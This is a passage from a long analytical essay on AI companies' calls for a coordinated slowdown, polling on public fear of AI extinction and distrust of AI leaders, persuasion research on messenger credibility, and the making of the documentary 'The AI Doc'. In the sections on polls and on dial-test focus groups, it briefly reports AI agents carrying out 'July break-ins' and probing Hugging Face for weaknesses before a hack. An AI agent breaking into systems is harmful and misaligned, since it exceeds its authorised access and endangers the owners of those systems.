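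A company also gives up little by asking for a collective slowdown. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the proposal more practical, but it also means that a chief executive who did not believe in the danger could endorse it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and argues that the companies should not set the pace.

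The defense excuses a company only for refusing to act alone, so lobbying against a rule that would also bind its competitors counts heavily against the company. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and reportedly worked against mandatory audits. Anthropic's draft bill is similar evidence against Anthropic, though weaker. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

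A company also has no excuse for not taking steps that would barely slow it down. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could guarantee minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals counts in its favor.

The defense would be weakest for a company with a clear lead, which could slow down without letting anyone less careful overtake it. Anthropic accepted this in the February policy. It committed to delay development if it had or was about to have a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and had "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it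 lost its lead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is clear, and while it and OpenAI both keep their strongest models private, each can say that the other may be close behind.

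## What the public believes about the risk and about the people who warn of it

Only governments can make every AI company slow down at once, and elected governments pay attention to what voters fear and whom they trust. On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very, 35% somewhat). It also reported that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% trusted them a lot.

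### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the people polled said both that they fear what AI leaders warn about and that they don't trust those leaders.

These answers are compatible. Distrust can itself be a reason for fear, as when a passenger thinks the pilot is careless. Trust also covers several things that Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate. A person may believe Dario Amodei when he says AI is dangerous, but doubt that he will give up money to make it safer or that he knows how to do so. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and anyone who believes him has a good reason not to trust the company with it.

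The fear may also come from films. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. When he talked about the larger danger, he brought up *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that "people relate to that", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

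The 73% also don't all share the leaders' central fear of losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who pictured a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus could easily be among the 73%.

Distrust of the industry predates the warnings of September 2026. In August 2023, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). That question was narrower than whether voters trust the industry, since people can trust a company and still want outside inspection.

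In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults what AI companies were trying to do by encouraging people to use AI. Most (78%) said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", and 71% said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have agreed with both. Many Americans therefore thought AI companies had both selfish and worthy aims, which a single question about trust can't capture.

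### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

Politico commissioned a poll from the London firm Public First, which surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. About half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither.

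The hype argument is therefore a minority view among the public, even if it is popular with critics of the industry. Public First's survey is evidence of the leaders' reputation but not of their motives, because the respondents know no more than the critics do about what Sam Altman privately thinks.

The choice between belief and marketing also has no answer for people who think a warning can be both sincere and promotional, or that a leader can believe in a danger and still exaggerate it. They had to pick the closer answer or neither. No pollster seems to have asked separately whether the leaders exaggerate a risk they believe in.

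In the same poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Many of that 22% may also be among the 26% who suspect marketing, but a person could think Altman is a cynic and still find Geoffrey Hinton convincing.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from these figures that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The figures show that most people agree with the leaders, but not that the leaders persuaded them. Public First began its survey the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and President Trump called the risk a hoax on the survey's second day, so some people probably answered with one of those statements fresh in their minds.

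### How the wording changes the result

Pollsters asked about AI and catastrophe in several ways in the spring of 2023. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In another early poll, YouGov asked how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity. On 14 April the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about the chance of extinction within fixed periods. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May that asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten civilization.

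| What people said | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten the future of civilization | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | YouGov | 44% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
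| AI is the most likely threat to humanity's existence | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Public opinion can't have changed enough in a few weeks to explain a range from 4% to 61%. "Could" gets the most agreement because it applies even if the chance is tiny. People who say they are "concerned" may expect the event, or may only think it would be terrible, just as parents can be very concerned about kidnapping while thinking it very unlikely.

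"Likely" is a better word for measuring belief, but some people who choose it may only be agreeing with a grim suggestion. In the early YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same about an alien invasion. The figures fall sharply when a pollster adds a deadline, partly because that excludes people who expect extinction in the distant future.

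The same caution applies to the polls of 2026. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a question that combined "concerned" with "could potentially", two phrases that are easy to agree with. On 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked the British public whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question measures something different, since people may disagree about whether a 2% risk is realistic.

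People also find AI less frightening when they compare it with other dangers. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August of that year to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, they most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two political issues. Politicians have more reason to respond to the 6%, who might change their vote over AI.

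Answers to policy questions depend just as much on how the question is asked. In Politico's poll, which offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Much of the apparent support for a pause seems to come from people who would settle for a slower pace, which is what Amodei and Altman had asked for.

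### Before and after the warnings

Two early YouGov polls allow a rough test of whether warnings raise concern, because the statement on extinction that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed came out between the two polls. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults that November, six months after the statement, 43% were. In late 2024, the share was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults with nearly identical wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The 2023 statement does not seem to have had a lasting effect, though it may have caused alarm that faded before November.

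The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people, and YouGov reported growing worry that month in both countries. In Britain, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. In the United States, it described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline on its poll of 18 to 21 September for *The Economist*.

Other measures of public opinion hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Most Americans also wanted slower development long before the companies did.

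| Date | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute | Prefer to slow AI development (voters) | 72% |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | AI development needs to slow | 66% |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 71% |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The first two figures come from Public Citizen's compilation, the third from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the last from the Associated Press story in Fortune. The pollsters and wordings differ, so the seven-point drop between May and October probably means little, but there is no sign of a jump. About 8 in 10 adults in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

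It is harder to tell how much fear of extinction itself rose. The Argument's poll in early summer found that about a quarter of voters thought extinction likely, and in mid-September 37% of adults told Public First that the risk was significant or that it was almost certain AI could destroy humanity. The higher figure may not reflect a rise in fear, because someone might call a one-in-ten risk significant without calling extinction likely. In March 2026 YouGov had found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% was far higher, but its question was about AI specifically and about a threat to survival, so the gap does not measure a change in opinion.

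Even if pollsters had asked identical questions on 1 September and 1 October, the answers would not have shown that the warnings caused a rise, because more news kept coming out about the July break-ins by AI agents. On the day Politico released its poll, the Express Tribune linked its story about the results to a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack. Amodei's essay was partly about that attack, so many people must have heard about the attack and the warning together. Public worry can also affect the warnings and their reach, since company leaders read polls, and a post like Coxon's spreads faster among people who are already worried.

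Attitudes to AI had also been worsening for other reasons. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose 13 points in one year. The Argument's pollsters found that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. They suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

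Familiarity with AI might also cause concern. In the early YouGov poll on threats to humanity, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If using AI makes people more worried, concern will rise as more people use it, whatever the chief executives say. But people who follow AI news closely may be more likely both to use AI and to worry about it. Only an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to hear a warning can separate the warning's effect from these other influences.

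### Liberals and conservatives

Almost all of the long-term rise in YouGov's figures comes from liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals made up about 27% of the adults in the CBS News poll of May 2026, so a 19-point rise among them would by itself raise the national figure by about five points.

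Both groups could hear the same chief executives, so the warnings alone do not explain why only liberals became more worried. The change of government is a more plausible explanation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a year and a half under a president who championed the industry, those figures had nearly reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. This shift came before the September warnings, and overall confidence barely changed.

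The conservatives' figure could have stayed at 44% because the warnings made some of them more worried while Trump's reassurances calmed others. People also change their political labels, so today's conservatives aren't exactly the people who called themselves conservative in 2023.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Equal shares of both groups thought this outcome almost certain. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still described AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

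Republicans who play down the risk may still want rules. Rutgers found that 57% of Republicans favored strict regulation of AI, only five points fewer than Democrats. Trump has not won over the public as a whole by dismissing the danger, since 67% of adults in the October AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

### Surveys that the companies run

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its staff's views on AI with those of the US public. It had polled both groups in August, before the September warnings. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

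Anthropic's staff may know something the public doesn't, because they see unreleased models and how fast models improve. But people who expect AI to transform science are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of the staff own a stake in the company. The staff who chose to answer the survey may also have been the most enthusiastic. The gap in expectations could mean that the public underestimates AI, that the staff overestimate it, or both.

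An outside poll provides a partial check. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how AI would compare with professionals at various tasks in ten years, and only 28% expected it to be better at conducting scientific research. More people expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 than expect AI to outdo ordinary researchers by 2036, which is consistent because one brilliant result requires less than being better at the job in general. Anthropic's question probably produced a more hopeful figure than YouGov's would have.

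Both results fit poorly with the hype argument. If extinction warnings worked mainly by making AI seem powerful, the people who fear it should also expect a lot from it. But Americans seem more willing to believe that AI might threaten their survival than that it will soon do science better than people. However, these figures come from different surveys, and both measurements of expectations predate the September warnings.

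A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything. It chooses the subject, and a question about Nobel-level discoveries puts AI in a better light than one about whether people trust Anthropic. It chooses how to describe the result, and the phrase "expectations gap" can suggest that the public needs to catch up. It can also decide which answers to publish. News organizations hold questions back too, as CBS News said it was doing in its May release, where it kept some for later. But a broadcaster has less to lose from an unflattering answer about an AI company.

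Anthropic has also surveyed 52,000 Americans. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 for Politico's 2,064 people. It would allow reliable comparisons between small groups, such as young workers in different industries. But the margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias from a leading question.

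Groups that want to restrain AI have the same power over their polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, reported that just under half of Americans could "accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans". To score that question, someone had to decide which answer was accurate. The institute's answer may well be right, but a quiz about deception early in a questionnaire could make people more suspicious of AI before they reach the policy questions.

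## What experiments show about who delivers a warning

Polls can show that people fear AI and distrust its makers, but not how they would react to the same warning from someone else. To find that out, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group the same message from a different speaker, and compare the groups' opinions afterward. Psychologists have run such experiments since about 1950, mostly on topics other than AI. They vary what they call source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker.

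### Trusted and distrusted speakers

In a classic Yale experiment, published in 1951 as *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear submarine. Some students believed the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same words believing they came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the four topics, a net of about 23% of readers moved toward the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they distrusted it. Both groups learned the facts in the articles equally well.

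Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement had fallen among students who read a trusted source and risen among those who read a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its author. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding listeners who the speaker was brought the difference back. Later research found the effect only under some conditions, chiefly when the argument is strong and people learn about the source after hearing the argument.

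The study's subjects were students, few of whom had a stake in the topics, and Oppenheimer differed from *Pravda* in expertise as well as honesty. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are harder to classify, because many people would call them experts without trusting them. Still, the fading suggests that suspicion of a company's motives may wear off faster than alarm at its warning. Someone who dismissed Amodei's botnet forecast as marketing in September might remember the forecast in October but forget who made it.

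### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Some participants read a newspaper interview in which a convicted criminal, Joe Napolitano, argued for either more lenient or stricter courts. Others read the same arguments from a prosecutor. When Napolitano argued for leniency, opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

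The result seems encouraging for a chief executive who says the company's own product is dangerous, but it may not apply. Readers could easily see that Napolitano, a criminal, had nothing to gain from longer sentences, whereas many critics suspect AI companies of profiting from fear.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how listeners infer two kinds of bias in a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias honestly reports a distorted view of the facts, perhaps shaped by their background or the people around them. A speaker with a reporting bias knows better but says what suits the occasion. Students read a political candidate's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some had learned that he had an environmentalist background or was addressing environmentalists, so they expected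 such a speech. Others had learned that his background or audience favored business, so the speech contradicted their expectations. He persuaded more of the second group, and they thought him less biased.

People who dismiss the warnings as hype are accusing AI leaders of a reporting bias. Evidence that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sincerely believes AI could kill everyone answers that accusation, but he could still have a knowledge bias after years among colleagues who share his fears. Audiences may also stop being surprised by the warnings. In 2023, most people didn't expect an AI executive, who had a product to sell, to warn of extinction. By late 2026 they had heard such warnings many times, so on this theory surprise should add less to the persuasiveness of another warning from Amodei than to that of a first one from Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

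A more recent experiment by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) supports the general idea. They showed Americans corrections of false claims about climate change and varied the party of the politician making the correction. Corrections from Republicans, whose party is more skeptical of climate policy, were the most persuasive. Here too, the audience could easily tell what the speaker's interest was.

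### Recognizing a sales pitch

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright offered a theory of how people respond when they suspect a speaker's motive. People draw on what they know about the topic, the speaker and the tactics that persuaders use. Their knowledge of tactics grows with experience and can change what a message means to them. For example, a shopper may enjoy a salesperson's compliment until she realizes that flattery is a sales tactic. People who recognize a tactic may still accept the message if they consider the tactic fair.

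Suspicion also takes effort. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) found that people watching a sales encounter suspected the salesperson's motives more readily than people busy taking part in it, unless the motive was obvious. Someone scrolling past a frightening headline may be more like the busy shopper. Public arguments about hype make the motive easier to think of, and company leaders have contributed to them. In April 2026, after Amodei had repeated a warning about unemployment just as Anthropic unveiled a powerful model, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

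If people respond to motives, telling them who paid for a message should weaken it. Martin Eisend and colleagues combined the results of about sixty papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020). Disclosure helped people recognize advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the credibility of the message, but the average effects were small. Nearly all this research concerns ordinary promotion, such as a blogger praising a product for money. It provides little evidence about a sponsor that calls its own product deadly, because disclosure in that case might make the message seem more honest.

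Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers knew that their conflict of interest would be disclosed, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with 1,601 people, labeling short arguments about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The label identified the author rather than a sponsor, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure keeps readers from being persuaded.

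### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract readers from present harms, as Ryan Calo and other critics fear. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them later to fit the data.

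One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

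The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. The adjusted *p* is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
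| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, although the evidence for this was weak in June, when the same question used a ten-point scale. Only one result suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply an effect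 between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. However, it covers only what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. It also doesn't cover effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. According to the review, the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question.

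People can also believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes might mobilize them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience they can relate to an AI takeover. The 1983 film *The Day After* did move the public on nuclear war, but the researchers argue that its viewers could picture Hiroshima.

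### Opinions before and after a warning

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35 more, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. They could match the two answers for 89 people.

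The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

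The survey had no control group because it took place at a public lecture, where Kestin and Soares could not randomly assign half the audience to a different talk. Their figures therefore combine the effect of the arguments with other influences on people's answers, such as wanting to agree with the speaker or having had an hour to reconsider the question. A comparison group that took the survey before and after an unrelated talk would have shown how much estimates change without the arguments.

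The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered nearly the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend and may have felt social pressure. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The audience survey suggests that sympathetic listeners can become more worried in an hour, but it doesn't show whether Soares's lack of an AI company to promote made a difference.

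An earlier study has the same gap. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch participants each and had them read or watch a news item about AI. According to its *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. One item was a video of Elon Musk and another was a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had no AI company. Comparing the two would not isolate the speaker's effect, because the words and pictures also differed.

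### Experiments that change the messenger

No published experiment seems to have given people the same extinction warning and randomly varied whether it came from a company head, an academic, an official or a former employee. Several studies resemble this design in some respects.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied the message and the messenger for 2,142 Americans. The text described either AI's environmental benefits or its costs, and it came from either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger affected only one of many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators, and that difference could easily be chance. The negative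 text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 10 points.

A scientist and a journalist are both outsiders, and the journalist was passing on scientists' findings. The experiment suggests that people don't care much which neutral party gives them bad news. It did not test how they would respond to a party with billions of dollars at stake.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, likewise randomized both the content and the source of messages in a representative US survey. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so this study does not address extinction either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is closer in subject. It randomly assigned AI experts to read texts by different authors, including the academic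 Stuart Russell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But each author made a different argument, so a difference between the groups could come from the author or the argument.

Toscano and Stone (2026) took the opposite approach in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. As part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, they asked voters to rate quotations without showing who had said them. An optimistic statement by Altman about scientific progress drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would have tested whether the speaker's identity affected their ratings.

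Engagious, a research firm, came closest to testing warnings from company heads. In July and August 2026 it played scripts to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions moment by moment on a dial. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the second round, the firm replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Listeners who would earlier have dismissed the danger as conjecture now took it seriously.

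That fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people need something they can picture. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an argument about AI making people dumber, and did not assign people to the scripts at random. The first round also had no version in which professors gave the warning. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, or found any expert's forecast unconvincing without an example.

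*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults that spring. The firm read them Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental existential risk and asked whether they trusted him to manage it. Most did not, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building what he warned about. The question does not separate belief in the warning from confidence in Musk. He is also a poor stand-in for AI executives in general, because many participants based their opinion of Grok, his company's chatbot, on their strong feelings about him.

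The Future of Life Institute polled adults on whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted, while one adult in five trusted nobody. These answers may not predict who persuades people. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a journalist shifted participants' views as much as a scientist did.

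### Against interest or a sales pitch

The closest evidence on how people interpret a company leader's warning is Politico's September poll, in which more people thought the leaders were sincere than thought the warnings were marketing. These two groups may react to a warning in opposite ways, which an average over the whole public could hide. The older experiments suggest how each group would react.

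| What to compare | If people hear a statement against interest | If people hear a sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| The same warning from a company head and a professor | The company head persuades about as well, or better | The professor persuades better |
| A company head who warns and one who reassures | The one who warns seems more honest | Neither seems honest |
| The warning with and without a note that fear attracts investors | The note weakens it | The note changes little, because people had already discounted it |

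The predictions also complicate the hype argument. If a warning works as advertising, it should work best on people who think it is sincere, because anyone who recognizes it as a pitch has reason to doubt both the product's power and its danger. Researchers should therefore ask people how capable and valuable they think the company's models are, as well as how dangerous.

Such an experiment would need no invented quotations, because both company heads and academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Researchers could truthfully attribute it to "the head of an AI company" or to "a computer science professor". Using job titles instead of names would keep participants' feelings about Musk out of the result. Other participants would read a reassurance from each kind of speaker, since Walster, Aronson and Abrahams could only detect the effect of self-interest by having Napolitano argue both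 sides. A random half of each group would also read the note about investors. To compare an employee who quit with one who stayed, researchers could use statements by Jacob Coxon and Hubinger, who said much the same thing in the same week.

Researchers need about 1,570 people for each version they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Four versions (two speakers, each warning or reassuring) would take about 6,300 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether the investors' note affects each speaker differently would take considerably more. A second survey a month later, with half the participants reminded who the speaker was, would show whether people still discount a company's warning once they have forgotten who gave it.

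## How access to company leaders shapes documentaries

A documentary maker has to persuade people to appear, unlike in an experiment, where the researcher chooses who delivers a warning. Because the head of an AI company can refuse, company leaders have some influence over films about AI even when their companies pay nothing and have no editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a film includes and how to frame it.

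Access to company leaders can shape a documentary through ordinary decisions. A director might want to interview Sam Altman because viewers will want to see him, and so pitch a film he would consider. Altman decides how long the interview lasts, which limits how many of his answers the director can challenge. The editors choose which critics appear near him and whether anyone replies to what he said. Altman controls only his own participation, but a director who wants it has a reason to plan the whole film around securing it.

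*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a good test of how access shapes a documentary because its makers have described in detail how they got and used interviews with Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in US theaters on 27 March. Roher appears throughout as an anxious man whose wife is pregnant, and he asks experts whether this is a good time to have a child.

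### Who started the film and who agreed to appear

The idea for *The AI Doc* came from campaigners, not from a company. Daniel Kwan co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won seven Oscars in March 2023. The following week, "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" asked him what he knew about AI, he recalls in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*. They were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with the social effects of technology. In the center's podcast with the producers, *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Raskin said he and Harris had wanted a film to do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear war. Both men appear in the documentary.

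Harris has no financial stake in the film's success, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, but he is campaigning for a cause. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reports that his center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Campaigners as well as companies may therefore have influenced the film.

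The film's financing is harder to trace. Focus Features, the distributor, named five producers in its announcement but no financiers. In interviews, the filmmakers mention no money from an AI company, but they don't say where the budget came from.

Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on *The Daily Show*, sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Over many off-the-record conversations, those six people helped him reach others and eventually the chief executives. Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article on Sundance's own website, that the team spoke to about 140 people in advance and filmed more than 40. Tremper says he also developed confidential sources among current or former employees of every laboratory. These sources could have helped the filmmakers check the executives' claims, but he doesn't say whether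 they did.

Roher says in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that most of the chief executives refused at first. He told TheWrap that the effort to change their minds was a "full-court press", in which the team looked for anyone who knew an executive's chief of staff or babysitter. Mark Zuckerberg declined. Elon Musk agreed but, in Roher's words, "ghosted us at the last minute".

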